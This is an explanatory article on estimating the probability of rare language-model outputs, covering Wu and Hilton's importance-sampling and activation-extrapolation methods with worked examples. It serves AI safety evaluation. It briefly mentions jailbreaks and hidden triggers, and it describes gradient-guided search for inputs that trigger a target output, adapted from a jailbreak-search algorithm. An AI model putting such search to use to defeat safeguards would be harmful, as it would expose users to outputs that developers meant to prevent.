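# Importance sampling and activation extrapolation for estimating rare language model outputs

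## Estimating an output too rare to sample

Low probability estimation is the task of estimating how often a machine learning model will produce an output that is too rare to appear in any practical number of trial runs. Physicists have simulated rare events for decades, and earlier work on image classifiers had raised the same question about neural networks. *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models* (Wu and Hilton, 2024) studied the question in language models. Gabriel Wu and Jacob Hilton, working at the Alignment Research Center, used models small enough to find the true probabilities by brute force. They tested two families of estimator against those probabilities. One searches for inputs that trigger the rare output, and the other extrapolates from values computed inside the network.

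Researchers study such small probabilities partly because deployed models handle far more queries than evaluations do. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) contrasts evaluation sets of hundreds to thousands of queries with deployed models that process billions a day. *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models* (Liu, Didier and colleagues, 2026) cites a figure of 2.5 billion messages a day for ChatGPT alone. At that volume, a behaviour with probability 10^-6 occurs about 2,500 times a day, and one with probability 10^-9 two or three times. Inputs also change after testing. A failure that almost never arises on test inputs can become common once users circulate jailbreaks (prompts written to defeat a model's safeguards) or the model meets a hidden trigger for the failure. *Estimating Tail Risk in Neural Networks* (Alignment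 Research Center) describes an AI engineering assistant that must never propose an action leading to large-scale harm. Billions of sampled requests might contain no such case, and the developer would still want to know whether the probability is truly negligible. A probability measured on one set of inputs may not hold for another. When an audience member at a talk raised this objection, Hilton (2025), in *Low probability estimation*, proposed choosing a broad distribution of test inputs, with many details randomised, so that the dangerous case has at least some small chance of appearing.

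### How a transformer arrives at its next token

A language model reads text as a sequence of tokens, which are short strings of characters, often words or pieces of words. Given some tokens, the model predicts the next one. The models in the 2024 study have a fixed vocabulary of 48,262 tokens. They are all transformers, the standard design for language models. The description of transformers here follows Wu (2025), *Deduction-Projection Estimators for Understanding Neural Networks*, a Harvard undergraduate thesis that covers the same experiments.

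The model first converts each input token to a vector of 512 numbers by looking it up in a table called the embedding matrix. A stack of layers then revises these vectors. In each layer, an attention block moves information from one position in the text to another, and a multilayer perceptron, a small neural network, transforms the vector at each position separately. The vectors that the model computes along the way are its activations, and their length, 512 here, is the model's width. The transformers in the study have one, two or four layers, while large modern ones can have more than a hundred.

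To predict the next token, the model takes the activation at the last position and multiplies it by a second table, the unembedding matrix, with 512 rows and 48,262 columns. This step, unembedding, produces one score for every token in the vocabulary. The score is called a logit, and M_i(x) will stand for the logit of token i on input x. A higher logit means a more likely token. The exact probability of token i is

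exp(M_i(x)/T) / Σ_j exp(M_j(x)/T),

where the sum runs over the whole vocabulary and T is a setting called the temperature. Suppose the two leading tokens have logits 5 and 4. At temperature 1 the leader is about 2.7 times as likely as the runner-up, and at temperature 0.1 about 22,000 times as likely. At temperature 0 the model simply outputs the token with the highest logit.

Wu and Hilton run their models at temperature 0, so a given input always yields the same output and the only randomness is in which input is drawn. In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) instead fix a prompt and ask how often the model's random sampling leads to a harmful reply. The two set-ups differ less in theory than they appear to, because the model's random draws can be counted as part of its input, as Hilton remarked, but in practice they require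 different methods.

The gradient of a logit lists how fast the logit would rise or fall if each number that feeds into it changed slightly. A backward pass through the network computes the whole list at once and takes about as much computation as running the model. Developers use gradients to train models. The search methods in the study use them to guess which replacement for an input token would raise a particular logit.

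### The formal problem

Let M be a language model at temperature 0, let D be a probability distribution over inputs, and let t be the target token, the single token whose appearance is in question. The task is to estimate

p = Pr[M(x) = t], with x drawn from D.

The model outputs the token with the highest logit, so p is also the probability that M_t(x) exceeds M_i(x) for every other token i. If the target token is "tree", Hilton's example, then p is the share of inputs, weighted by their probability under D, for which the model outputs "tree".

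This is a narrow case of a broader problem, in which the model M can be anything that maps inputs to outputs, and a test C returns 1 for outputs of the kind under study and 0 for the rest. The goal is to estimate Pr[C(M(x)) = 1]. The test can be quite elaborate. For example, *Low Probability Estimation in Language Models*, Alignment Research Center's post about the study, formalises "the model writes buggy code" by asking a second language model whether the code has bugs and checking whether its answer ends in yes. A single token is a much poorer stand-in for a dangerous act, and according to the post, a developer who feared one particular token could simply filter it out. But a single token is useful for comparing estimators, because nobody can dispute whether the event took place.

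Wu and Hilton restrict D as well. They fix an input length k and draw the token at each position independently of the others, so that the probability of a whole input is a plain product:

p(x) = p_1(x_1) · p_2(x_2) · … · p_k(x_k).

The positions in real text are not independent, because each word constrains the next. Assuming independence makes the probability of any input easy to compute, and one of the search methods is defined only for independent positions. But computing p exactly by summing p(x) over all the inputs that lead to t is still infeasible. Even with only 100 possible tokens at each of 25 positions, there would be 10^50 inputs to check.

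### Why counting fails

Naive sampling estimates p by running the model on n inputs drawn from D and dividing the number of hits, meaning runs that output the target token, by n. This estimate, p̂, is unbiased, meaning that its expected value is p. It is hard to improve on for common outputs.

Sampling a model directly gives almost no information about the probability of a rare output. If an output has probability p = 10^-8 and we draw 2^16 (65,536) samples, the expected number of hits is 65,536 × 10^-8, or about 0.0007. Only about one in 1,500 such experiments would produce a hit, and the rest would give an estimate of exactly 0. The smallest possible nonzero estimate is 1/65,536, or about 1.5 × 10^-5, which is about 1,500 times too high.

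The table below applies the same arithmetic across the range of probabilities in the study. Its last column is for a much larger sample of 2^32 runs, about 4.3 billion.

| True probability p | Expected hits in 2^16 runs | Chance of no hit in 2^16 runs | Expected hits in 2^32 runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10^-5 | 0.66 | 52% | 42,950 |
| 10^-6 | 0.066 | 94% | 4,295 |
| 10^-7 | 0.0066 | 99.3% | 429 |
| 10^-8 | 0.00066 | 99.93% | 43 |
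| 10^-9 | 0.000066 | 99.993% | 4.3 |

If n runs produce no hits, we can still say with 95% confidence that p is below about 3/n. For 65,536 runs, that bound is 4.6 × 10^-5, but every probability in the table is below it. An output with probability 10^-5 and one ten thousand times rarer will usually both produce no hits, and so get the same bound.

Adding runs reduces the error of naive sampling only slowly. The typical relative error is about 1/√(np), so an error of 10% requires around a hundred hits. At p = 10^-8, that takes 10^10 runs, more than 150,000 times the budget above. Liu and colleagues estimate that an event of probability 10^-5 needs around 10^6 samples, which would yield about ten hits and a relative error of roughly a third.

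### The models, inputs and budget of the 2024 study

The test bed consists of three transformers, of one, two and four layers, that the interpretability researchers Neel Nanda and Joseph Bloom released in 2022. The models were trained on web text and Python code. All three have a width of 512 and a vocabulary of 48,262 tokens, so they differ mainly in depth.

Wu and Hilton built eight input distributions. Some imitate code and others natural language, but only in that tokens appear about as often as they do in such text.

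| Name | Length in tokens | What an input contains | Use |
|---|---|---|---|
| hex | 33 | hexadecimal characters only | development |
| camel | 33 | tokens with an initial capital and then lower-case letters, as in Python names | development |
| colon | 34 | tokens from Python code, always ending in a colon | development |
| if | 34 | tokens from Python code, always starting with "if" | development |
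| caps | 21 | "He screamed:" or "She screamed:", then capitals and punctuation | held back |
| english | 26 | English words, word pieces and punctuation | held back |
| spanish | 25 | letters and spaces, weighted by frequency in Spanish | held back |
| icl | 29 | a repeated pattern of letters and words | held back |

A hex input starts with a string like "aa5acbf6aad4688" and continues similarly. An english input contains English words in no grammatical order, such as "is invent School not found from cm an in one". The icl distribution is more structured than the others. It is named for in-context learning, a model's ability to pick up a pattern from the prompt. Its inputs spell out ARCTHEORY with a random word after each letter, as in "A for American R for Return C for crack". Each input then ends with a random letter followed by "for", and a model that has picked up the pattern should continue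 with a word beginning with that letter.

To get reference values for p, Wu and Hilton ran each model on 2^32 random inputs from each distribution and counted how often it output each token. Every run outputs a token, so one batch of runs gives frequencies for the entire vocabulary. With three models and eight distributions, the total is about 100 billion runs, which is practical only because the models are small. The reference values for the rarest tokens are noisy, since a token with p = 10^-9 appears only about four times in 2^32 runs.

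For each of the 24 combinations of model and distribution, they randomly chose 256 target tokens from those whose reference probability, based on these counts, was between 10^-9 and 10^-5. For two of the models, the hex distribution had only 159 and 135 such tokens. This gave nearly 6,000 estimation problems, with probabilities spanning four orders of magnitude.

Each method then had a budget of about 2^16 model calls, 1/65,536 of the number used for the reference values. Wu gives two reasons for this budget. It is low enough that naive sampling would almost never produce a positive estimate, and high enough that one of the extrapolation methods could still work. That method combines every sample with every other, so 2^16 samples make 2^32 pairs, in principle enough to register an event of probability 10^-9. The first reason is weaker at the upper end of the range, where a token with p close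 to 10^-5 would appear at least once in nearly half of all runs of that size.

Because naive sampling returns 0 so often, Wu and Hilton score a constant in its place, the single number that best fits all the targets in a setting. A method that does no better than this constant gives no useful information about which tokens are rarer than others.

To avoid tuning the methods to the test, they also used only the first four distributions during development and turned to the other four once the methods were final. The results were qualitatively the same on both halves. This protects against choices that happen to suit hex strings or Python code. It doesn't show whether the results hold for larger models or for inputs whose tokens depend on one another, because neither half included these.

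In *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, Parulekar and Liu (2026) reused the test bed's three models, eight distributions, reference probabilities, and split into development and held-out halves. They tested a new estimator and a new way of scoring the earlier estimators.

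## Importance sampling guided by gradients

Importance sampling draws inputs from an altered distribution, called the proposal distribution, that makes the rare output common, and corrects for this by weighting each hit. We write q(x) for the probability of input x under the proposal distribution.

To derive the correction, write 1[M(x) = t] for a quantity that equals 1 when the model outputs the target token and 0 otherwise. Multiplying and dividing by q(x) leaves the probability unchanged:

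p = Σ_x p(x) · 1[M(x) = t] = Σ_x q(x) · (p(x)/q(x)) · 1[M(x) = t].

The last expression is an average over draws from q. An estimator can therefore draw n inputs x_1, …, x_n from q, run the model on each, and compute

p̂ = (1/n) Σ_j (p(x_j)/q(x_j)) · 1[M(x_j) = t].

The weight p(x)/q(x) corrects for sampling inputs from q instead of p. If an input is a thousand times more common under q than under p, each hit on that input counts as one thousandth of a hit. The estimate is unbiased as long as q gives nonzero probability to every possible input that produces the target.

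For example, suppose that an input has three positions, each of which independently holds token A with probability 0.01, and that the model outputs the target only on the input AAA. Then p = 0.01^3 = 10^-6. Let q raise the probability of A to 0.5 at every position and shrink the probabilities of the other tokens in proportion. On average, one draw in eight from q is AAA, and each of these draws has weight (0.01/0.5)^3 = 8 × 10^-6. A thousand draws give about 125 ± 10 copies of AAA, so the estimate of p has a relative error of about 8%. Naive sampling would need about 1.4 × 10^8 runs to reach the same relative error.

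Raising A to 0.9 would cut the error to about 2%, and raising it to 1 would remove the error, since every draw would then hit with a weight of exactly 10^-6. In general, the perfect proposal, p*, is the original distribution restricted to the inputs that produce the target and rescaled to sum to 1, so p*(x) = p(x)/p on those inputs and 0 elsewhere. Beh, Flayac and colleagues (2026), in *Consistency considerations for rare-event importance sampling*, call it the zero-variance distribution, because a single draw gives the exact answer. Nobody can use it directly, since computing its weights requires knowing p, but a practical proposal should approximate it.

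### Covering every trigger

A proposal that produces plenty of hits can still give a badly wrong estimate. Suppose BBB is a second trigger (an input that produces the target), and B also has probability 0.01. The true p is now 2 × 10^-6. The proposal above raises only the probability of A and roughly halves that of every other token, so BBB comes up about once in 7.8 million draws. Almost every run of 1,000 draws will contain some 125 hits on AAA and none on BBB, and will return about 10^-6, half the true value. About one run in 7,800 will contain BBB, and that single hit, with a weight of 7.8, makes the estimate nearly 4,000 times too high. The average over all possible runs is still exactly right, but a single run is unlikely to be close to it.

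A typical run doesn't reveal the problem, because all the hits have the same weight and their spread suggests the same 8% accuracy as before. Chatterjee and Diaconis (2015), in *The sample size required in importance sampling*, warn against using the sample variance to judge whether an estimate has converged. Hilton described the same trade-off in choosing a proposal. The proposal should concentrate on triggers because they start out so rare, but if it concentrates on a tiny subset of them, the rest get enormous weights. Adversarial training, by contrast, can make use of a single trigger.

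How many draws are enough depends on how well q covers p*. The usual measure is the Kullback–Leibler divergence,

D(p*‖q) = Σ_x p*(x) · log(p*(x)/q(x)),

which is zero when the two distributions match and grows as q neglects inputs that p* favours. Chatterjee and Diaconis proved that about exp(D(p*‖q)) draws are both necessary and sufficient, provided that the logarithm of p*(x)/q(x) does not vary much from one trigger to another. With AAA as the only trigger, the divergence is log 8, so the required number of draws is on the order of eight. For naive sampling, where q is the original distribution, it is on the order of a million.

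With BBB as a second trigger, the same formula gives about 3,900 draws, which is far too few because the divergence averages over two triggers that q treats very differently. Beh and colleagues found that, in the limit, the estimate converges to the truth if and only if n is large compared with p*(x)/q(x) for nearly all triggers drawn from p*. This ratio is 4 for AAA and about 3.9 million for BBB, so a reliable estimate would take many millions of draws.

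The cross-entropy method, a standard way to choose q in rare-event simulation, picks the proposal with the smallest D(p*‖q) from some convenient family. If the family consists of distributions with independent positions, the best choice gives each token the frequency it has at that position among triggers. For the triggers AAA and BBB, this means drawing A or B with equal probability at each position, so a quarter of all draws are triggers. But measuring those frequencies requires triggers, and none are available at the start.

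### ITGIS: changing the odds of each token

Wu and Hilton devised two importance sampling methods. One of them, Independent Token Gradient Importance Sampling (ITGIS), uses gradients in place of the missing frequencies. It still samples each position independently and changes only how often each token appears there.

A gradient describes the effect of small changes, but tokens are discrete. ITGIS therefore represents an input as a one-hot table, with one row per position and one column per token in the vocabulary. Each row has a 1 in the column of the token that is present and 0 everywhere else. Multiplying the table by the embedding matrix gives the vectors that enter the first layer, and this calculation also works for fractional entries. The gradient of the target logit M_t with respect to the entry for position i and token v approximates how fast the logit would rise as that entry increased.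 The difference between the values for two tokens at the same position estimates the effect of swapping one for the other. One backward pass gives these values for every token at every position, about 1.6 million in total for a 33-token hex input.

The estimate is crude, because replacing a token is a large step and the network is not linear. ITGIS averages it over many inputs drawn from the proposal to get a score s_i(v) for token v at position i, and then adjusts the original probabilities by

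q_i(v) ∝ p_i(v) · exp(s_i(v)/T),

where ∝ means that the values at each position are rescaled to sum to 1. Statisticians call this exponential tilting. T is a temperature, but it has nothing to do with the temperature at which the model produces its output, which stays at 0. A high T leaves the distribution nearly unchanged, and a low T piles probability onto the highest-scoring tokens. Wu notes that, for given scores, this form of q maximises the average score minus T times the divergence D(q‖p) from the original distribution. T thus sets the price of departing from ordinary inputs.

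In the AAA example, suppose A scores higher than every other token by the same margin. A margin of about 4.6T multiplies the odds of A by 99, which raises its probability from 0.01 to 0.5. The table shows the effect of then doubling or halving T. Its last column gives the chance that 1,000 draws include BBB, a trigger that the scores do not favour.

| Temperature | Probability of A | Share of draws that give AAA | Relative error on AAA, 1,000 draws | Chance of seeing BBB |
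|---|---|---|---|---|
| doubled | 0.09 | 0.08% | 115% | 8 × 10^-4 |
| original | 0.5 | 12.5% | 8% | 1 × 10^-4 |
| halved | 0.99 | 97% | 0.6% | 1 × 10^-9 |

At the doubled temperature, nearly half of the runs contain no hits. At the halved temperature, the estimate for AAA is very good, but the proposal gives almost no probability to BBB.

The definitions are circular, since the scores are averages over draws from q and q depends on the scores. ITGIS deals with this by repeated refinement. All scores start at zero, so the first proposal is the original distribution D, and each round then has four steps:

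1. Draw a batch of inputs from the current proposal.
2. Run the model forwards and backwards on each input, and average the gradients over the batch.
3. Combine this average with those of earlier rounds, multiplying the influence of each earlier round by 0.9 for every round since.
4. Build the next proposal from the combined scores.

Each batch also yields an estimate of p, weighted using the proposal that generated it, and the final output is the mean of these estimates. Every round fixes its proposal before drawing its batch, so each estimate is unbiased and so is their mean. However, the early proposals are still close to D, so their batches usually contain no hits. If the first tenth of the rounds produce no hits and the rest estimate p well, the final output is about 10% too low.

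### MHIS: walking through whole inputs

Some outputs depend on combinations of tokens, which a proposal cannot capture by changing each token's probability separately. Wu's example is a target logit that is high only when the last two tokens are the same. If an input has eight positions, each filled from 100 equally common tokens, and the target appears only when the tokens match within each of four successive pairs, its probability is 100^-4, or 10^-8. Every token is still equally common at every position among the inputs that produce the target, so the cross-entropy method with independent positions returns the original distribution and does no better than ordinary sampling. An independent proposal could produce the target more often by favouring one token at every position, but it would then miss almost all the other matching inputs.

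Metropolis–Hastings Importance Sampling (MHIS) scores the input as a whole, using the target logit itself:

q(x) = p(x) · exp(M_t(x)/T) / Z, where Z = Σ_x p(x) · exp(M_t(x)/T).

The normalising constant Z makes the probabilities sum to 1. Computing Z is infeasible because it requires a sum over all inputs, and q cannot be sampled directly because it no longer factors into separate positions. MHIS instead uses the Metropolis–Hastings algorithm, a random walk that, in the long run, spends a fraction q(x) of its time at each input x.

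The walk starts at an input drawn from D and changes at most one token per step. Each step picks a position i at random and computes the gradient g of the target logit there. It then draws a replacement token v with probability proportional to p_i(v) · exp(g(v)/T), which gives a candidate input x′. Wu and Hilton adapted this move from Greedy Coordinate Gradient, an algorithm that uses gradients to search for jailbreak prompts. If φ(x′|x) is the probability of proposing x′ from x, the walk computes

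r = q(x′) · φ(x|x′) / (q(x) · φ(x′|x)).

The walk moves to x′ with probability r, or with certainty if r is 1 or more. If it doesn't move, the current input counts again as a sample. Once the walk's position follows q, moves from x to x′ are as frequent as moves from x′ to x, so the position continues to follow q. The unknown Z appears in both q(x′) and q(x), so it cancels in r.

Substituting the definitions also cancels the original token probabilities and leaves

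r = (N(x)/N(x′)) · exp([M_t(x′) − M_t(x) − g(x′_i) + g′(x_i)]/T).

Here g′ is the gradient at x′, and N(x) and N(x′) are the sums that normalise the probabilities of the replacement tokens at x and x′. If the target logit were a sum of separate contributions from each position, the gradient would predict the effect of every swap exactly, r would equal 1, and the walk would accept every candidate. In a real network the gradient is often wrong, and rejecting some candidates corrects for its errors.

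Since the walk begins at an ordinary input, its early steps do not represent q, and MHIS discards them as a burn-in period. Later samples are still less informative than independent draws, because consecutive inputs differ in at most one token. Here too, the samples can contain only one of the two triggers that q includes. Getting from AAA to BBB takes three replacements, and if the mixtures in between have low logits, a walk that reaches AAA may stay near it for the rest of the run.

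### Weights and the normalising constant

The weight for MHIS follows directly from the definition of q:

p(x)/q(x) = Z · exp(−M_t(x)/T).

Inputs with a higher target logit get smaller weights because q inflates their frequency the most. The pseudocode in the 2024 paper and in Wu's thesis appears to give the inverse weight, exp(M_t(x)/T)/Z, although the text of the thesis correctly gives p(x)/q(x). With the inverse weight, the AAA example would return about 15,600, which cannot be a probability, so the error is probably only in the printed pseudocode.

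The weight still contains Z. Averaging exp(−M_t(x)/T) over draws from q cancels the exponential in q's definition and gives exactly 1/Z, so the samples from the walk can also supply an estimate of Z. Inserting that estimate turns the formula for p̂ into a ratio:

p̂ = Σ_hits exp(−M_t(x_j)/T) / Σ_all exp(−M_t(x_j)/T).

This self-normalised estimate is the hits' share of the total weight, and it is no longer exactly unbiased. The proposal q also has to cover ordinary inputs with low target logits as well as the triggers, because the denominator includes both. Chatterjee and Diaconis show that the sample size required for a self-normalised estimate depends on the divergence between q and the whole original distribution.

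The AAA example shows how large the resulting error can be. If each A adds the same amount to the target logit, MHIS has the same proposals as the table. In the row where A has probability 0.99, 1,000 independent draws with known weights estimate p to within about 0.6%. But inputs with no A make up 97% of the original distribution, and this proposal produces one only once in a million draws. The sampled denominator is therefore far too small, and the self-normalised estimate is typically more than 3,000 times too high. Wu found that in practice it did not matter much how Z was estimated, because most of the error came from other steps. The temperatures used were probably gentler than the one in this example.

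### What the methods require

Both methods need gradients, which require a backward pass through the entire model. They also need exact input probabilities, because ITGIS's weights and both methods' proposals depend on the original distribution. ITGIS is defined only for inputs with independent token positions, and MHIS relies on this independence to draw replacement tokens conveniently. For more realistic text, Wu suggests defining the input distribution with a separate generative model, but the methods would then need to be adapted.

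Wu and Hilton tuned the temperature T separately for each setting, using target tokens more common than those in the test. Ordinary sampling can measure the frequency of a common enough token, so a developer could tune T this way without knowing the rare tokens' probabilities. But the best T for a common token may be too high for a rare one, which generally needs a stronger tilt to produce any hits.

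Finally, importance sampling requires a separate run for each target token, because the scores and the walk both depend on that token's logit. With naive sampling, the same batch of samples can be used for every token in the vocabulary. Estimating 256 targets by importance sampling, at 65,536 model calls each, takes about 17 million calls.

### How zero estimates arise

If a run of either method draws no triggers, its estimate is zero because every term in the sum is zero. Let h be the hit rate, the probability that a draw from the proposal is a trigger. The chance that n independent draws contain no hit is (1 − h)^n, or about exp(−hn). With 65,536 draws, a 95% chance of at least one hit requires h to be about 4.6 × 10^-5. For a target with p = 10^-9, the proposal must therefore make triggers about 46,000 times more common than under the original distribution. MHIS generally needs a higher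 hit rate because its samples are correlated. Parulekar and Liu found that both methods frequently returned zero for the rarest targets.

This can happen when the temperature is too high, the gradient points towards the wrong tokens, or the walk stays in the wrong region. The choice of score is another difficulty, because both methods reward a high target logit, but a hit requires that logit to exceed all 48,261 others. Inputs that raise both the target logit and a rival logit can score well without producing a hit.

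A zero from importance sampling is also weaker evidence that p is small than a zero from naive sampling. After n independent draws without a hit, the 3/n bound from naive sampling applies only to h, and p could be much larger if the proposal has made the triggers less likely. Zero estimates also make the methods harder to score, because some common error measures are undefined at zero.

Wu describes one existing family of samplers as a more advanced version of these methods, though he and Hilton did not test it. In *Probabilistic Inference in Language Models via Twisted Sequential Monte Carlo* (2024), Zhao, Brekelmans and colleagues build many token sequences in parallel, one token at a time. After each token, their sampler can copy the promising partial sequences and drop the others, so it doesn't waste computation completing them. A learned "twist function" scores each partial sequence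 by estimating the value of its completions. Accurate twist functions make the sampler more efficient, but the estimate of the normalising constant is unbiased even with poor ones. If the value is 1 for triggers and 0 for everything else, that constant is p.

In the AAA example, a suitable twist function would keep only the sequences that consist entirely of As so far. About one in a hundred sequences survives each of the three stages, so the product of the three survival rates is 10^-6. With 10,000 sequences at each stage, the relative error is about 17%, even if the sampler draws tokens at their original frequencies. Learning the twist function would be the hard part, because the signal is 1 on one input in a million and 0 on the rest, so training would almost never encounter a nonzero value. Replacing this signal with exp(M_t(x)/T), which MHIS uses in its proposal, would provide a graded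 signal, and reweighting could then recover p.

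## Extrapolating from the distribution of final-layer activations

Activation extrapolation can give a positive estimate without finding an input that produces the target token, whereas importance sampling returns zero whenever its search finds no such input. Activation extrapolation runs the model on ordinary inputs drawn from D, fits an idealised probability distribution to the resulting activations or logits, and computes the probability under that distribution that the target token has the highest logit.

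Wu and Hilton fit their distributions to the final activation v, a vector of 512 numbers that the unembedding matrix maps to the logits. If w_i is the column of that matrix for token i, the model outputs the target token t exactly when v · (w_t − w_i) is positive for each of the 48,261 other tokens i. The weights therefore determine exactly which values of v produce the target. The distribution of v is unknown, and each method models it differently.

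These methods don't need exact input probabilities or a backward pass through the model. The Alignment Research Center points out that they could be applied unchanged to inputs whose tokens depend on one another. Repeating them for another target token takes little compute, because the same batch of 65,536 activations works for every target token in a setting.

### A bell curve fitted to the gap

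Gaussian Logit Difference (GLD) is the simplest version, which Wu and Hilton included as a baseline. For each sampled input it records the gap between the target logit and the highest logit,

Δ_t(x) = M_t(x) − max_i M_i(x).

The gap is negative when another token has the highest logit and zero when the target does. GLD computes the mean μ and standard deviation σ of the gap over the samples, then fits a Gaussian with those values. Its estimate of the target's probability is the probability that this Gaussian assigns to values of 0 or more, which depends only on the ratio of μ to σ. For example, if the mean is 5.6 standard deviations below zero, the estimate is about 10^-8.

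μ and σ describe the bulk of the samples, but the probability being estimated depends on the tail. Among 65,536 draws from a true Gaussian, the most extreme typically lies only about 4.2 standard deviations from the mean, so the samples provide almost no evidence about the distribution at 5.6. The extrapolation is also very sensitive to errors in σ. If the true σ is 10% larger than the fitted one, the probability rises from 10^-8 to about 1.7 × 10^-7.

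Assuming the wrong shape for the distribution causes larger errors than misestimating σ. Suppose that the gap is Gaussian with mean −10 and standard deviation 1 on 99% of inputs, and that the other 1% end in a token that makes the target more likely and shifts the mean to −5. The true probability is then about 3 × 10^-9, nearly all of it from the small group. A single Gaussian fitted to all the inputs has mean −9.95 and standard deviation 1.12, and it gives about 3 × 10^-19, which is ten billion times too low. The fit can also overestimate p. If no input can bring the gap to zero, p is 0, but the fitted curve still extends past zero, so GLD gives a positive estimate.

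Mixtures like this are plausible when inputs consist of discrete tokens. Wu describes the real activation distributions as highly non-Gaussian, especially when the input distribution has few possible inputs.

In practice Wu and Hilton replaced the exact Gaussian probability with

exp(−(αμ/(σ + ε))² + β) + γ,

which has the shape of a Gaussian tail but four adjustable constants. They chose the constants to minimise the error over all the target tokens of a distribution, using the true probabilities. The constant α can correct for tails that are uniformly thicker or thinner than a Gaussian's. It cannot help when one token's gap has a thick tail and another's a thin one, because both get the same correction. GLD ended up barely better than guessing a constant.

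### Quadratic Logit Decomposition

Quadratic Logit Decomposition (QLD) grew out of an attempt to model all the logits as Gaussian. According to Hilton, the fitted Gaussian fit the tails poorly and was mainly useful because it could be split into two independent parts. QLD keeps this split without assuming that the logits are Gaussian.

The method starts by collecting n final activations, one for each random input, and whitening them. Whitening changes coordinates so that the new ones have mean 0 and variance 1 and are uncorrelated with each other. If μ is now the mean activation, Σ is the covariance matrix of the samples and A is any matrix with AAᵀ = Σ, the whitened activation is

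u = A⁻¹(v − μ).

Suppose an activation has two coordinates, where the first has variance 1 and the second equals the first plus unrelated noise, also of variance 1. Whitening can keep the first coordinate and subtract it from the second, leaving only the noise. Real activations also need heavy rescaling. Parulekar and Liu found that in these models, a few coordinates of the final activation vary far more than the rest just before the last normalisation step. After whitening, one unit of distance is one standard deviation in every direction.

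QLD then chooses a direction based on the target token. In whitened space, the origin is the average activation, and the activations that produce the target form an acceptance region with flat sides, each set by one rival token. QLD finds the point in this region closest to the origin. The vector from the origin to this point, with direction d and length ℓ, is the smallest change to the average activation, measured in standard deviations, that makes the model output the target. If whitened activations were Gaussian, this point would also be the most likely activation in the region.

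The vector must satisfy 48,261 linear inequalities at once, and Wu and Hilton found it with a randomised projection routine. Parulekar and Liu later found that the public code marked some constraints as violated when the solution met them by a small margin. Correcting this error improved QLD's results over the published ones.

With d fixed, each whitened activation splits into a part a along d and a part b across it:

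a = (u · d)d,  b = u − a.

The part along d amounts to a single number, and the part across it covers the other 511 dimensions. QLD now pairs the a of every sample with the b of every sample, including its own. This turns n real activations into n² synthetic ones, and the estimate is the fraction of them that fall in the acceptance region:

p̂ = (number of pairs (i, j) with a_i + b_j in the acceptance region) / n².

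With 65,536 samples there are 4.3 billion pairs, and the smallest nonzero estimate is 2.3 × 10^-10.

A toy example with only one dimension across d shows how recombining components can produce hits when none of the samples is a hit. Suppose four samples have components along and across d of (3.4, 1.0), (0.2, 0.1), (−0.5, 0.6) and (−1.1, −0.9), and the model outputs the target when the component along d exceeds 3 plus twice the size of the component across it. None of the four samples qualifies. The first comes closest, but its component of 1.0 across d raises the threshold to 5. Pairing its 3.4 with the second sample's 0.1 gives a hit, because the threshold is then only 3.2. This is the only hit among the 16 possible pairs, so the estimate is 1/16, whereas naive sampling would give 0.

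Unlike GLD, QLD doesn't assume a particular distribution for either part. It only makes an assumption about how the parts combine. If 1% of inputs form a distinct group, about 655 of the 65,536 samples come from that group, and the calculation uses their components unchanged.

### Counting four billion pairs

Testing every pair would take 4.3 billion checks for each target token. QLD avoids this because the part along d is a single number. As that number varies with b_j fixed, the difference between the target's logit and each other token's logit changes at a constant rate. Each other token therefore sets either a lower or an upper limit on the number, and the target has the highest logit only between the highest lower limit and the lowest upper limit. In the toy case, a sample whose component perpendicular to d is 0.1 has a lower limit of 3.2 and no upper limit.

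QLD sorts the n values along d once. For each b_j it computes the two limits and finds their places in the sorted list by binary search, which takes about 16 steps per limit. The number of values between the two places is the number of hits for that b_j. The searches for all 65,536 samples take about two million steps, so most of the compute goes to running the model to collect the activations.

Wu notes that the same idea works with more than two parts. Splitting the space into k parts gives n^k synthetic samples, or 2.8 × 10^14 for three parts, but the sorting trick depends on separating one dimension from the rest. Wu and Hilton also tried replacing the samples of one part with a fitted Gaussian. The Gaussian can give a nonzero estimate even when every synthetic sample lies far from the acceptance region, but it performed worse than ordinary QLD.

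### Uncorrelated is not independent

Recombining parts from different inputs is valid only if a and b are independent. Otherwise the synthetic activations follow a different distribution from the real ones, and the estimate is biased however many samples go into it.

Wu and Hilton base this step on the presumption of independence, which Christiano, Neyman and Xu describe in *Formalizing the presumption of independence* (2022) as a default for quantities that are too hard to compute exactly. If we know the probabilities of two events but nothing about how they are related, the default estimate of the probability that both happen is the product of the two. For example, a random integer up to N is prime with probability about 1/ln N, so the default estimate is that x and x + 2 are both prime for about N/(ln N)² values of x up to N.

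The default assumption of independence can be revised when someone notices a connection. If x is an odd prime, x + 2 is also odd, which doubles its chance of being prime. Christiano and colleagues report that all the known corrections together raise the estimate by about 30%. The same reasoning gives the same initial prediction for x and x + 1, but that prediction is completely wrong because one of any two consecutive numbers is even, so 2 and 3 are the only such pair.

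QLD makes one correction of this kind, whitening, which removes any linear correlation between a and b in the samples but no other kind of dependence. Suppose a is a standard Gaussian variable and a coin toss decides whether b equals a or −a. The correlation between them is zero, yet they always have the same absolute value. Both exceed 3 in about one case in 1,500, but multiplying their separate probabilities gives one in 550,000, which is 370 times too low. The product can also be far too high. A value of a above 3 never occurs together with a b between −1 and 1, but under independence this would happen about once in 1,100 cases.

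Parulekar and Liu found that QLD generally overestimated probabilities on the benchmark, especially for the rarest tokens, and they point to heavy tails and outliers that can survive whitening. The coin-toss example suggests how this might happen. Suppose some inputs produce activations that are large in many directions at once. A large a then tends to come with a large b, which is likely to raise another token's logit. Recombination pairs the large a with a modest b from another input, so the target token gets the highest logit in a combination that the network seldom produces.

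Christiano and colleagues have in mind an estimator that changes its answer whenever someone points out a new connection. QLD has no step for making such changes, so a researcher who learned that large values of a and b occur together would have to design a different decomposition.

### Splitting the rarity evenly

Even when the two parts are independent, QLD is efficient only if the target requires something unusual from both, because pairing still draws each part from just n samples. Wu and Hilton illustrate this with three scenarios, which the table expresses using two independent standard Gaussian variables, one for each part.

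| The target appears when | Samples needed | Samples needed for p = 10^-9 |
|---|---|---|
| a is large, whatever b is | 1/p | 1,000,000,000 |
| a + b is large | p^(-1/2) | about 32,000 |
| a + 2b is large | p^(-5/9) | 100,000 |

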